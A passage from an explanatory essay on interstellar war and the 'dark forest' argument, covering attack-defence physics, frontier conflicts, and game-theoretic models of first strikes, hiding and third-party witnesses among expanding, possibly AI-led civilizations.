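With the physics corrected, Millidge's argument mostly holds when a prepared defender faces an equal. Lasers need larger apertures, which makes them harder to build, and the error about milliseconds doesn't affect the conclusion. But faster projectiles let an attacker achieve surprise with few resources, and the possibility of sweeping the whole galaxy also favours the attacker. The defender could counter both by building outposts and thick shields, and a civilization with a galaxy's resources could probably supply enough of them.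 Nobody has published an estimate of the total resources each side would need, so "the defender has the advantage" is a judgement about several separate contests, and the size of the advantage is unknown.

The assumption that the two sides are equal matters more than any of the numerical errors. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, an expanding civilization ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies, so a border galaxy might face many enemies. A hundred galaxies together could cut the time needed to burn through a kilometre of ice from 1.5 billion years to 15 million. Organizing this would take tens of millions of years, because most of the galaxies are tens of millions of light-years apart, and the defender's own neighbours could shoot back. Still, a civilization that concentrates its forces better might win battles that would be hopeless in Millidge's duel.

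He also leaves out espionage, persuasion and hacking. He expects defenders to have the advantage in cyber warfare, because keeping a secret is mathematically easier than breaking it. Hanson likewise guesses that mature civilizations would be fairly immune to malicious messages. This is a big assumption to make about an AI-led civilization, because if copies of the same system run every galaxy, a message that corrupts one of them might corrupt them all.

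### Distance and the scale of war

Sandberg thinks war "looks unlikely on some size scales but not on others". In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Someone on Mars is much safer, because a missile takes months to get there and the target can move in the meantime. But once a civilization can travel easily between stars, each planetary system becomes an accessible target again. At the scale of a galaxy, setting up a conflict may once more take so long that the defender benefits, although Sandberg says this is very unclear and depends partly on physics.

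The table shows why distance matters so much for lasers. It assumes that the target changes its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker last observes it.

| Distance to target | Age of the information when the beam hits | How far the target has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour (within a planetary system) | 2 hours | 7 km |
| 4 light years (nearest stars) | 8 years | 250,000 km |
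| 50,000 light years (halfway across a galaxy) | 100,000 years | 21 times the Earth–Sun distance |
| 2.5 million light years (nearest large galaxy) | 5 million years | 1,050 times the Earth–Sun distance |

The area the attacker has to search grows with the square of the drift. Millidge therefore finds that attack and defence are much more evenly balanced within a galaxy than between galaxies, and that the defender has only a small advantage within a galaxy.

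### War at the frontier

First contact may look more like a war within a galaxy than like Millidge's war between Andromeda and the Milky Way. The two civilizations first meet at their newest settlements. The settlers there have had little time to take stars apart or build outposts, and they probably live close to stars because they need power to grow. Both sides would then be the careless defenders that Millidge describes.

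The vulnerable zone is fairly thin. If a galaxy takes 5 million years to settle and fortify, and the frontier advances at 0.9 of light speed, the unfinished galaxies form a belt 4.5 million light years deep. That is deep enough for only one or two large galaxies, in a civilization that may be hundreds of millions of light years across. The last of these galaxies would be finished 5 million years after the frontier stops. A laser beam from a finished galaxy 10 million light years further back would take at least 10 million years to reach the border, so it would arrive too late unless it was fired before the civilizations met.

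Local forces would therefore decide most of the fighting, as Hanson expects. Sending help from elsewhere takes a lot of energy or a lot of time. Accelerating one kilogram to 0.9 of light speed takes as much energy as fusing about 185 kilograms of hydrogen releases, before any losses. Reaching 2% of light speed takes only about 30 grams of hydrogen, but each light year of the trip then takes 50 years.

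The fiercest contests might be over galaxies that both sides reach at nearly the same time, where arriving earlier is a large advantage. If each settler's machinery doubles every ten years, one with a century's head start will have about a thousand times as much as its rival, until one side runs out of material. Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's settlement, after which one side holds it permanently. *Space races*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Sandberg's study of intergalactic settlement, examines how a species should expand if it wants to settle the universe before its competitors, which might include another part of its own civilization.

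A victory at the border would not leave the rest of the enemy's territory open to conquest, because the galaxies behind the border have had longer to prepare. The steady advance in Hanson's nightmare could therefore happen only if finished galaxies surrendered or fled, or if the attacker could bring overwhelming force against each one in turn.

### Weapons that dispersal would not stop

Spreading out protects a civilization from weapons that hit one place at a time, but it would not protect against vacuum decay. Some physicists have suggested that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, an energetic enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one. That region would grow at nearly the speed of light, and the laws of physics inside it would be different enough to destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, and shields and moving habitats would be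 useless against it.

Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible or how much energy would trigger it. If a civilization in Andromeda set it off in the Milky Way, the bubble would leave nothing to conquer and would reach Andromeda 2.5 million years later. Only an attacker who wanted destruction or didn't mind dying would have a reason to use it. Sandberg points out that the destruction would still be limited, because cosmic expansion carries distant regions away too fast for the bubble to reach them.

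Other weapons, such as ones that make stars explode or collapse large bodies into black holes, would destroy less but be easier to aim. A defender that had already emptied its stars would be less vulnerable to them. Millidge's conclusion holds only for known physics, because if any weapon of this sort required few resources, even the best-prepared defenders could lose their advantage.

### Harm without conquest

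Even a very strong defence leaves room for threats, because a few successful shots can cause harm. Suppose that a bombardment uses 5 units of the attacker's resources, destroys 3 of the victim's, and gains no territory. The attacker would lose by carrying it out. But if the victim believes the attack will happen, it can reduce its losses by handing over 2 units to prevent it, and the attacker gains those units without firing.

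## Does safety require destroying other civilizations on sight?

A civilization that does not want to conquer its neighbour might still attack it for fear of being attacked first. The best-known version of this idea is in *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second book of the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy. In the novel, the universe is like a dark forest full of armed hunters. Each hunter keeps quiet because any other that hears it will shoot.

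### The argument in the novel

Liu starts from two axioms. Survival is the first need of every civilization, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He then adds two ideas. The first is the "chain of suspicion". You can't tell whether another civilization is friendly, and even a friendly one can't tell whether you are, so it may attack because it fears you, or because it fears that you fear it. The second is the "technological explosion", in which a weak civilization may leap ahead of you in less time than it takes to exchange messages. In Liu's argument, these two ideas make it dangerous to wait and find out more.

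Liu's characters conclude that a civilization should hide and should destroy any other civilization it finds, but it could do either without the other. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), for example, treats hiding and sending out killer probes as alternative strategies.

In the blog post *Dark Forest Theory*, Changkun Ou (2026) models the argument as a game and finds a much stronger case for hiding than for striking first. Ou checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions. But nobody can check the assumptions against real civilizations.

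### What the axioms leave out

Two civilizations could satisfy both axioms and still live in peace. For example, they might be able to verify each other's intentions, or a stronger power might punish whichever one attacked. Strikes might almost never succeed, or the two might interact so often that each could deter the other by threatening to retaliate later. Ou adds five conditions to exclude such cases, but each may fail for AI-led civilizations that have been expanding for a long time.

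| Condition | What it means | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No higher authority | Nobody enforces agreements or punishes attackers | Other civilizations might do so |
| Unverifiable intentions | Friends and enemies can send the same messages | A friend might send a signal that an enemy couldn't afford |
| Slow messages | News is old when it arrives, and exchanges are rare | A patient AI might not mind the wait |
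| Technological leaps | A harmless civilization may soon become dangerous | Old civilizations may have little left to invent |
| Advantage in striking first | An attack can improve the attacker's chance of survival | A prepared target may survive and shoot back |

The effect of slow messages depends on the delay multiplied by the rate at which a civilization discounts the future. An AI that values each year a billionth less than the year before would discount a reply that takes 2 million years by only about 0.2%, so it could care a great deal about retaliation that far in the future.

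Technological leaps add to the number of civilizations that Ou counts as threats. Suppose 3% of civilizations are hostile now and 2% of the rest will become able to destroy you before you can check on them. Ou would then count about 5% as threats. This assumes that a civilization able to destroy you will also want to, which Ou acknowledges is a modeling choice. If expanding civilizations already have nearly the best possible technology, as Hanson assumes, few will leap ahead.

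Civilizations living on very fast ships may be an exception. At 99% of light speed, about seven years pass in the surrounding galaxies for each year on board, so rivals seem to the crew to develop seven times as fast. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* argues that this gives such civilizations a strong motive to hide or strike first.

*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) gives a different reason why civilizations might not learn each other's intentions. It argues that words get their meaning from use in a shared context, so two species can't learn each other's language just by exchanging signals. In the paper's informal analysis, this lack of communication creates a Hobbesian trap, in which fear drives both sides to the risk-dominant choice, the one that is safer when neither can predict what the other will do, even though it may destroy them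 both. Expanding civilizations could watch each other for millions of years before they meet, but translation requires interaction, and two civilizations expanding quickly toward each other have time to exchange only a few messages.

Even with perfect translation, an enemy could lie. Ou suggests that a friendly civilization might prove its goodwill through a sacrifice, such as irreversibly disarming itself. This works only if an enemy would lose at least as much from the sacrifice as it would gain from being trusted, and an enemy planning a surprise attack might gain a great deal.

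Ou's equations never use Liu's second axiom, that matter is finite. Scarcity might make civilizations more hostile, but the case for striking first doesn't depend on it.

### The choice after detection

Suppose that two civilizations have found each other, and each must decide whether to strike or wait. Ou describes the choice with four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that a strike destroys its target, which is the same for both sides.
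- *M* is the loss from extinction.
- *K* is the cost of launching a strike.
- *r* is the chance, in a civilization's own estimate, that the other side will strike.

A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike works, so its expected loss is *rqM*. A civilization that strikes pays *K*. It dies only if its own strike fails, which has a chance of 1 − *q*, and the target's return strike then succeeds, which has a chance of *q*. Its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Striking is therefore better when

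*rqM* > (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*.

Dividing both sides by *qM* gives the threshold:

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

If extinction is far worse than the cost of a strike, the last term is close to zero and the threshold is about 1 − *q*. The threshold never falls below 1 − *q*, however large *M* is. Both striking and waiting can lead to extinction, so even a civilization that values survival above everything else shouldn't attack at the slightest fear.

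The table gives a civilization's chance of dying if *M* is very large and 5% of civilizations always strike. The other 95% are peaceful, meaning they strike only out of fear.

| What the other side might do | *q* = 0.9, wait | *q* = 0.9, strike | *q* = 0.4, wait | *q* = 0.4, strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hostile 5% strike (*r* = 0.05) | 4.5% | 9% | 2% | 24% |
| Peaceful civilizations strike half the time (*r* = 0.525) | 47% | 9% | 21% | 24% |
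| Everyone strikes (*r* = 1) | 90% | 9% | 40% | 24% |

When *q* is 0.9, the threshold is a 10% chance of attack. If peaceful civilizations expect one another to hold back, each faces only a 5% chance of attack, so waiting is safer and restraint is stable. But this restraint is fragile, because if more than about 5% of peaceful civilizations were expected to strike, the total chance of attack would exceed 10% and the rest would do better to strike too. If peaceful civilizations were equally likely to strike or wait, waiting would be about five times as deadly as striking, which makes striking risk-dominant.

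When *q* is 0.4, the threshold is 60%. Restraint is again stable, and it is now also risk-dominant, because waiting is slightly safer at even odds. Mutual striking remains an equilibrium in both cases, since a civilization that is certain of being attacked does better to strike. Striking becomes risk-dominant when *q* exceeds (1 − *π*)/2, where *π* is the share of civilizations that always strike. With a 5% hostile share, this happens when *q* passes 0.475.

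Risk dominance can also predict which equilibrium civilizations will end up in. The economists Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that players in games like this one settle on the risk-dominant choice if each is slightly unsure of the payoffs. Ou proves a version for the dark forest. If each civilization has a slightly inaccurate estimate of *q*, then under certain technical assumptions about those estimates, each strikes when its estimate is above the boundary and waits when it is below.

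### Where the chain of suspicion stops

In the novel, each side's suspicion seems to increase the other's until war is certain. A simple calculation appears to support this. If there is a 5% chance that the other side is a threat, and a peaceful civilization strikes with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being attacked, the chance of attack rises to 9.75% at the next step of reasoning and 14.3% at the one after. It passes 50% at the thirteenth step and keeps rising towards 100%.

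Ou used this calculation in an earlier version of the post but rejected it in the September 2026 revision. The calculation assumes that some peaceful civilizations would attack with almost no provocation. If they all follow the threshold above, with *q* at 0.9, none will strike while the danger is only 5%. Each can work out that the others will also hold back, so each still puts the danger at 5% however many steps of reasoning it considers.

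If 15% of civilizations were hostile, that would already be above the threshold, and every peaceful civilization would strike. The outcome depends on whether the initial fear is high enough to justify an attack. Thinking longer about the other side's fears doesn't add to the danger by itself.

### Why hiding needs weaker assumptions

Before others detect it, a civilization can broadcast its presence or try to hide. Broadcasting might bring trade or knowledge, while hiding uses resources and gives up those benefits. In Ou's model, hiding is better if the extra risk of extinction from broadcasting, multiplied by *M*, exceeds the benefits of contact plus the value of the resources spent on hiding.

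Suppose that broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of detection from 10% to 60%, and that only the hostile 5% attack those they detect. With *q* at 0.9, detection carries a 4.5% risk of death. Broadcasting adds 2.25 percentage points of risk, so hiding is worthwhile if it sacrifices less than 2.25% of *M*, including the lost benefits of contact. With *q* at 0.4, the limit is still 1%. Weak weapons therefore undermine the case for striking first much more than the case for hiding. The case for hiding requires only that some civilizations are hostile, that silence makes detection less likely, and that extinction is bad enough to outweigh what hiding sacrifices.

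This result does not always hold, because the benefits of contact could be large. *The game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models civilizations that are either interested in communication or belligerent, and finds that the best policy is to broadcast some of the time. The best rate of broadcasting is roughly inversely proportional to the risk and can be extremely low, but it is above zero.

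Other models make exposure more dangerous by assumption. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, model Liu's story as games of survival, deterrence, first contact and a "big bang". According to Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, an outside civilization in some of these games immediately destroys anyone whose position becomes known. Silence is an easy choice under that rule, but the rule assumes that an outside civilization is willing and able to kill.

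Expanding civilizations are mostly too conspicuous to hide, so the important part of the dark forest argument for two of them at first contact is the case for striking first.

### Weapons already in flight

In the bottom row of the table on striking and waiting, both sides strike and each has a 91% chance of survival. That can't be right if each strike has a 90% chance of working, because it would require each side to fire before the other. Ou's payoff for striking doesn't include *r*, so it ignores the chance that the enemy has already fired a weapon, perhaps a thousand years ago, which destroying the enemy's home won't stop.

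To correct for this, let *s* be the chance that your strike lands before an enemy that intends to attack has fired. If the enemy fires first, its weapon kills you with probability *q*, whatever you do. Otherwise, you die only if your strike fails and the return strike succeeds. Suppose each side has one weapon for a first strike, and *K* is negligible. Striking is then better than waiting only when

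*r* > (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q* + *qs*).

| Chance that your strike lands before the enemy fires (*s*) | Threshold for striking, *q* = 0.9 | Threshold for striking, *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 18% | 75% |
| 10% | 53% | 94% |
| 0% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

With *q* at 0.9, striking remains risk-dominant unless *s* falls to about 10%, so the correction makes little difference if the attacker has a fair chance of being first. Over cosmic distances, the attacker may not have that chance. Suppose two civilizations 3 million light years apart detect each other at the same moment. A laser beam fired immediately takes 3 million years to arrive, so it can prevent an attack only if the enemy waits that long before firing. An AI system that can decide within a day will have fired long before the beam arrives.

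An attacker is much more likely to strike first if it finds the target before the target finds it. But a target that doesn't know the attacker exists isn't about to attack it, so the reason for striking must be fear of what the target will do later, after it has found the attacker or grown stronger.

Ou's first simulation shows the effect of such one-sided detection. In it, a hundred civilizations inherit whether to broadcast and whether to strike any civilization they find. When 10% of civilizations were hostile and strikes worked 70% of the time, broadcasters fell from 70% of the population to at most 5% in every run. Strikers also fell to at most 2% of the peaceful civilizations, even though striking would be risk-dominant if both sides had detected each other. Most targets hadn't found their attacker, so destroying them rarely prevented an attack, while failed or visible strikes put the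 attacker in danger. Striking survived only when hostile civilizations were common, strikes almost always worked, and no other civilization could see them.

A strike can still help against an enemy that would keep attacking, because it may prevent later attacks even though it doesn't stop one already on its way. In Dam's model, which runs in steps, a civilization can still act in the step in which a strike destroys it. In one three-step example, a known aggressor attacks in every step after the first. A civilization that strikes from the start is alive at the beginning of 2.63 steps on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing.

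### What an AI would lose

Ou's threshold assumes that a single strike can end a civilization. An AI-led civilization with copies in a million galaxies could lose one galaxy and be almost unharmed. Even one well-defended galaxy might survive a strike, because the physics of attack and defence appears to favour a prepared defender.

A civilization with many galaxies can retaliate even after a successful strike on one of them. Let *M* now be the value of one galaxy, and suppose that the target always fires back at one of yours. The expected loss is then *qM* + *K* if you strike and *rqM* if you wait, so waiting is better however much you fear an attack. A first strike protects the attacker only if it disarms the victim. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) applies the lessons of the Cold War to interstellar conflict and argues that even irrationally aggressive civilizations can probably be deterred.

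The cost of a strike, *K*, also matters more when only one galaxy is at stake. Suppose a successful strike prevents any retaliation, an assumption that favors the attacker. If *K* is half the value of a galaxy and a strike succeeds with probability *q* = 0.9, striking is the better choice only when the chance of being attacked is above 66%, up from 10% when *K* is negligible. This makes restraint risk-dominant. If *K* is more than 81% of the galaxy's value, mutual striking is no longer an equilibrium.

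An AI might also care about other goals more than survival. In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane argues that any advanced civilization would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goals. On this view, survival is a means to those goals, so a civilization could rationally risk it for a large enough gain. Suppose an AI values only the number of galaxies it controls. It can hide in one galaxy forever, or expand to a million with a 10% chance of losing everything. Expansion gives it an average of 900,000 galaxies, so it would expand.

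The same AI might also attack to gain territory, a motive Ou's model leaves out. If a successful strike lets the attacker take territory worth *G*, the threshold for striking falls by *G*/*M*, and when *G* is large enough, the attacker has reason to strike even without fearing the other civilization. But that is ordinary conquest, and it depends on whether the attacker can take a galaxy without using up or ruining more than it gains.

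An AI that cares more about a goal than about its own existence might accept destruction if copies elsewhere, or another civilization, would continue to pursue that goal. Such an AI would have much less to fear from a neighbour with similar goals.

### When one side is stronger

The case for striking first is stronger when the target is weak but growing. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilizations whose technology grows along S-shaped curves. A stronger civilization always destroys a weaker one within its range, and attacks and observations are instantaneous. These assumptions favour the attacker, because a stronger side need not fear a return strike.

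In Kuusela and Roy's main experiments, the stronger civilization believed that the weaker one might overtake it. When attacking carried no penalty, the stronger side always attacked. Kuusela and Roy then gave both civilizations a moral objection to attacking, modelled as a penalty one-tenth as large as the loss from being destroyed. A stronger civilization that treated its neighbour's actions as random still attacked when it was fairly sure of being overtaken. The stronger civilization never attacked when it understood that its neighbour was a rational agent and knew that the neighbour had the same moral objection.

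Some attacks returned when each side thought there was a 50% chance that the other had no moral objection. The stronger side then attacked in up to about 23% of runs, but the margins of error are almost 25 percentage points, so this is weak evidence about how often attacks would happen. Still, attacks appeared in every setting where the stronger side was most certain of being overtaken, at rates between 14% and 23%. Reasoning about the other side's thinking fully prevented attacks only when the other side's intentions were known.

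In Ou's second simulation, which allows for light delays, failed strikes and retaliation, weak civilizations are again in the most danger. The simulated civilizations grow, learn from the attacks they see and make decisions using Ou's formulas. Peaceful ones struck 68% of the civilizations they found that were at most a fifth of their size, but only 1% of their equals and none that were larger.

When Ou removed hostile civilizations, peaceful ones still struck a median of 37% of the civilizations they found, almost the same share as before. These attacks depended on a strike causing the attacker very little loss, 0.05% of the loss from extinction. When Ou raised that figure to 5%, the median fell to 1%. When all civilizations had equal and unchanging capabilities, none struck first.

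These results suggest that the logic of the dark forest is a greater danger to a young species than to a mature civilization that meets an equal. Large differences in strength could still arise in newly reached galaxies, where even a short head start matters. The earlier settler could have a strong reason to destroy its rival there before the rival grows, even if the two civilizations are evenly matched overall.

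### Only two players

Most of these arguments assume that no other civilizations are involved. Kwan Hong Tan's preprint *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game* (2026) addresses the conditions for hiding, attacking first and making credible contact. In a Bayesian game, players are unsure of one another's type, such as whether another player is hostile. Dam groups Tan's model with those of Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis and of Kuusela and Roy, as models in which the set of players is known.

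A real civilization couldn't be sure it had found everyone nearby, so it might have to consider unseen witnesses who would punish an attack. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that finding one neighbour would suggest many others are still unseen, and that their presence could prevent the Hobbesian trap.

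## Do unseen third parties make a first strike too risky?

An attack powerful enough to cripple a civilization gives off light, and a civilization that the attacker has never detected may see it. The witness might decide that it could be next and attack first. According to Dam, Yu (2015) makes this argument in *The Dark Forest Rule* by changing Liu's picture of the hunter. In Yu's version, a hunter who shoots a child in the forest may bring better hunters looking for whoever fired. Yu advises a civilization that discovers another to keep its distance, neither studying nor destroying it.

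The risk of exposure also reduced strikes by peaceful civilizations in the second simulation in *Dark Forest Theory*. In the standard setting, they struck a median of 36% of the civilizations they found. When a strike had a 60% chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else, the median fell to 14%.

### Four conditions for getting away with it

In *MAD with Aliens?*, Korhonen lists four conditions that an attacker must meet to escape punishment:

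- It has correctly identified everything it needs to destroy.
- Its weapons hit those targets hard enough.
- The victim permanently loses the ability to retaliate.
- No other civilization is both able and willing to attack it in response.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions gives the chance of escape. An attacker that is 95% sure of each has about an 81% chance of escape (0.95⁴) and an 18.5% chance of punishment. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance of punishment is 34%.

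Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the conditions are independent, or if each probability already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Otherwise, if each of four conditions has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 80%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. Korhonen gives a reason to expect the failures to overlap. Advanced species are probably rare, so any third party is likely to be an offshoot of the victim or the attacker, and offshoots of the same species are likely to be in contact. A colony of the victim that the attacker had missed would be an unidentified target, a survivor and a witness at once. The four conditions would then tend to fail together, so the chance of escape would be above 81%.

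The formula also counts every failure as a punishment, although survivors might be too weak to hit back or might stay quiet to avoid a second attack. If they retaliated only half the time, the 18.5% would fall to about 12%. Still, an attacker would have to worry about survivors for a long time. Five thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen's figure is 700 years, which would require growth of 2%.)

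Korhonen uses the Cold War to judge whether an 18.5% chance of losing everything is enough to deter an attack. Analysts have treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population, so Korhonen suggests that an expected loss of 1–10% of what a civilization has may be enough. An 18.5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 18.5%, well above that range.

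This comparison suits a civilization that lives on one planet. An expanding civilization has far less to lose from one return strike, but it couldn't meet the third condition against an equal, because no first strike could disarm a million galaxies. It would almost certainly face some retaliation, even if no third party saw the attack. Third parties therefore matter most when the victim is small enough to destroy completely, which is also when the case for striking first is strongest.

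An attacker can't always be sure that a small victim is what it seems. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilization might secretly watch over younger ones, or build decoys that look primitive, to lure out hostile civilizations and destroy them.

### Would the witnesses do anything?

Punishing an attacker uses resources and could provoke a strike on the punisher. Witnesses might still punish it, because an attacker that has shown it is willing to kill is a more definite danger than an unknown neighbour. Korhonen also cites simulations of rival states in which aggressive states do worse in the long run than peaceful ones that watch for aggression and act together against it.

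But each witness might prefer to leave the punishment to someone else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and Navarro and Pereau apply it to the destruction of a newly discovered planet. Dam reports that in their game, the chance that at least one player acts approaches 1 − *c*/*v* as the number of players grows, where *c* is the cost of acting and *v* is what each player gains if somebody acts. If the same reasoning is applied to punishment and the cost is half the gain, the chance that at least one witness acts is 75% with two witnesses and falls toward 50% as more are added. Adding witnesses can therefore make punishment less likely, unless they can agree on who should act.

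Witnesses would also have to be quite dangerous to change the decision in a two-player standoff. In the earlier case, strikes work 90% of the time and extinction is far worse than the downsides of launching a strike. Without witnesses, striking is better once the chance of being attacked exceeds 10%. If striking also brings a separate 5% chance of being destroyed by a witness, that threshold rises only to 15%. If 5% of civilizations are always hostile, restraint becomes risk-dominant only when the chance of being destroyed by a witness exceeds about 42%.

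Finally, witnesses deter only attackers that consider them. Tan's second preprint of September 2026, *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?*, simulates a galaxy that civilizations enter and leave. By Dam's account, each attack makes nearby observers more hostile, but an attacker deciding whether to strike considers only retaliation from its target. In such a galaxy, witnesses could fail to prevent a conflict and then spread it. Tan concludes that a dark forest arises only under some conditions.

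### Does one neighbour imply many?

Jebari and Asker argue, more hopefully, that undetected civilizations could make a first strike less likely. If humanity found one civilization nearby, we should infer that many more exist. Since we are still here, something may be preventing them from attacking us. If our new neighbour reasons the same way, neither of us expects an attack, and we avoid the Hobbesian trap, in which each side strikes first because it fears the other will.

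The first step is sound, because finding one civilization is evidence that civilizations are common. Suppose they are either so common that the chance of finding one within a certain distance is 50%, or so rare that it is one in a million. If both possibilities seemed equally likely before, finding one within that distance makes the first possibility 500,000 times as likely as the second. The inference would be much weaker if the neighbour shared our origin, for example because life had travelled from one star to the other.

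The same reasoning applies to expanding civilizations that start much farther apart. If there is about one per sphere with a radius of a billion light years, a sphere with twice that radius contains about eight. Most of them could still be invisible to us if their frontiers move fast.

The inference from many civilizations to a restraint on attack is weaker, and Dam says that Jebari and Asker leave open what the restraint might be. Civilizations might fear punishment, or they might be hidden from one another. A dark forest could be full of living civilizations that nobody has attacked because nobody has found them. Their survival wouldn't suggest that a civilization is safe once another has detected it. Weapons might also fail over long distances, or an attack might already be on its way.

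A neighbour that has been conspicuous for 100 million years is better evidence. Others have had time to see it, so its survival suggests that they are unwilling to attack it or unable to destroy it. Either would reassure a civilization of similar strength, but if the neighbour survived because of its defences, its survival should not reassure a young species that lacks them.

The last step requires both sides to draw the same conclusion. If strikes usually work, even a small chance that the neighbour finds the argument unconvincing could make striking first the safer choice.

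### What an incomplete list does to the argument

In a September 2026 paper, Dam examines what a civilization can conclude without assuming anything about those it hasn't detected. In the model, a civilization has found one other nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. It can never know that it has found all the others.

Suppose a civilization has found a neighbour and worked out which choice would let it survive longest if nobody else were involved. Dam proves that this choice is guaranteed to remain the best on average only while there is less than a certain probability that an unseen agent will attack the civilization, help it or strike the neighbour. Above that threshold, there is some belief about what unseen agents would do under which another choice is better. If an unseen agent could be as near as the known neighbour, the threshold is below one half for every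 choice, unless the civilization knows that every other choice would destroy it.

Time in the model runs in steps, with a first step and *n* later ones, where *n* is at least 2. Let *m* be the number of extra steps that the civilization expects to survive by making the better choice when no unseen agent acts, and let *a* be its chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it. The threshold is

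*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

The formula comes from the worst case for the favoured choice. In this case, unseen agents almost certainly destroy the civilization soon after it makes that choice, but protect it almost perfectly if it makes the other one. The other choice then gives it nearly *a*(*n* − 1) more steps than the favoured one. If this case has probability *w*, the favoured choice is still better on average when (1 − *w*)*m* is greater than *wa*(*n* − 1). Solving for *w* gives the threshold, which is always below one half because *m* is smaller than *a*(*n* − 1).

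Dam's main example is the known aggressor from the previous section, which attacks in every step after the first. Each attack has a 99% chance of destroying the civilization. The civilization's own strikes work 90% of the time, and *a* is 0.9.

| Later steps (*n*) | Extra steps gained by striking (*m*) | Most that unseen agents could take away, *a*(*n* − 1) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
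| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

Even if the other side is certain to attack, striking first is guaranteed to be the better choice over 200 later steps only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is below about 4%. Without help, the civilization has a 10% chance of dying from other causes in each step, so striking gains it at most about seven steps, whereas a powerful protector could keep it alive for nearly all 200.

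The very low figure therefore depends on the possibility of almost perfect help from unseen agents. If their help could raise the chance of surviving a step to only 95%, the threshold over 200 later steps would be about 30%. If they never helped, it would be 47%. The threshold also depends on how far away they are. Over six later steps, it rises from 39.8% to 76.8% if no unseen agent can respond before the fifth. But a civilization can't be certain that no unseen agent is closer.

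Even past the threshold, a civilization should strike the aggressor if it expects that doing so won't change the rate at which unseen agents attack, however high that rate is. The theorem gives the point beyond which facts about the detected civilization alone can't settle whether to strike, and it relies on a rather contrived worst case. Dam states that the results "recommend no course". Arguments that consider only the detected civilization have the same weakness whether they favor restraint or striking.

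Unseen agents can even make striking safer. In another of Dam's examples, the known neighbour is harmless, but two hostile civilizations are out of sight. One is strong and already knows where the deciding civilization is. The other is weak and will find the deciding civilization only if the deciding civilization strikes. Each hostile civilization has a single attack and wants to destroy as much as it can with that attack.

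If the deciding civilization does nothing, the strong enemy attacks it, with a 99% chance of success if the target still exists. If the deciding civilization strikes its harmless neighbour, the weak enemy notices and attacks it before the strong enemy does, with a 10% chance of success. Because the target might already be destroyed, the value the strong enemy places on attacking it falls from 0.891 to 0.803. Another target is worth 0.847, so the strong enemy attacks that one instead. The deciding civilization expects to be alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

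With these numbers, the strong enemy changes its mind only if the other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891. No civilization should expect to be saved this way, but the example shows that unseen civilizations are not always a reason against a strike.

### Earth is still here

Earth's survival is evidence against these fears, but how strong it is depends on what would trigger an attack. A civilization *d* light years away sees a sign of life *d* years after the light leaves Earth, and its fastest weapon needs another *d* years to arrive. So if Earth has shown a sign for *T* years, its survival rules out civilizations that would reliably destroy it in response to that sign, but only those within *T*/2 light years.

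| What triggers an attack | How long Earth has shown it | Distance within which such killers are ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of life | 500 million years, for example | 250 million light years |
| Radio signals | About 100 years | About 50 light years |
| Expansion across space | Not yet | None |

These distances ignore cosmic expansion and assume that the killers were already there when the light passed. Slower weapons would shorten the distances. If the weapons travelled at half the speed of light, the 250 million light years would become 167 million.

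Our survival so far is good evidence against nearby civilizations that destroy all life they see, but very weak evidence against ones that attack only after a species develops technology. Korhonen estimates that even a million civilizations in the Milky Way would be about 200 light years apart, so an attack provoked by our first radio signals would typically arrive at least 400 years after we sent them. However, he considers waiting for technology a deeply flawed strategy, because a hostile civilization a billion years old could have placed automated sentinels around most stars long ago and destroyed any threat before it developed.

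The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, since anyone who asks the question lives on a planet that nobody has destroyed. Under the self-indication assumption, our survival is still evidence that the universe is safe, because safer universes contain more observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption, it may be only weak evidence, because every observer in a dangerous universe has also survived so far.

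Even if Earth's survival counts fully as evidence, it is weak evidence about frontiers that meet in the distant future. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, civilizations typically start between 0.4 and 2.5 billion light years apart, farther than the evidence covers. Those civilizations might also treat a rival differently from a planet of animals. Korhonen argues that a civilization has little reason to destroy something that can never threaten it, so one that would have spared Earth might still attack an equal.

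### Expansion in plain sight

The other objection is that a dark forest needs civilizations that hide, and an expanding civilization can't hide. Using energy gives off heat, and taking stars apart changes how a galaxy looks. A civilization could stay hidden by using very few resources, but that would leave nearly everything to any neighbour that chose to grow.

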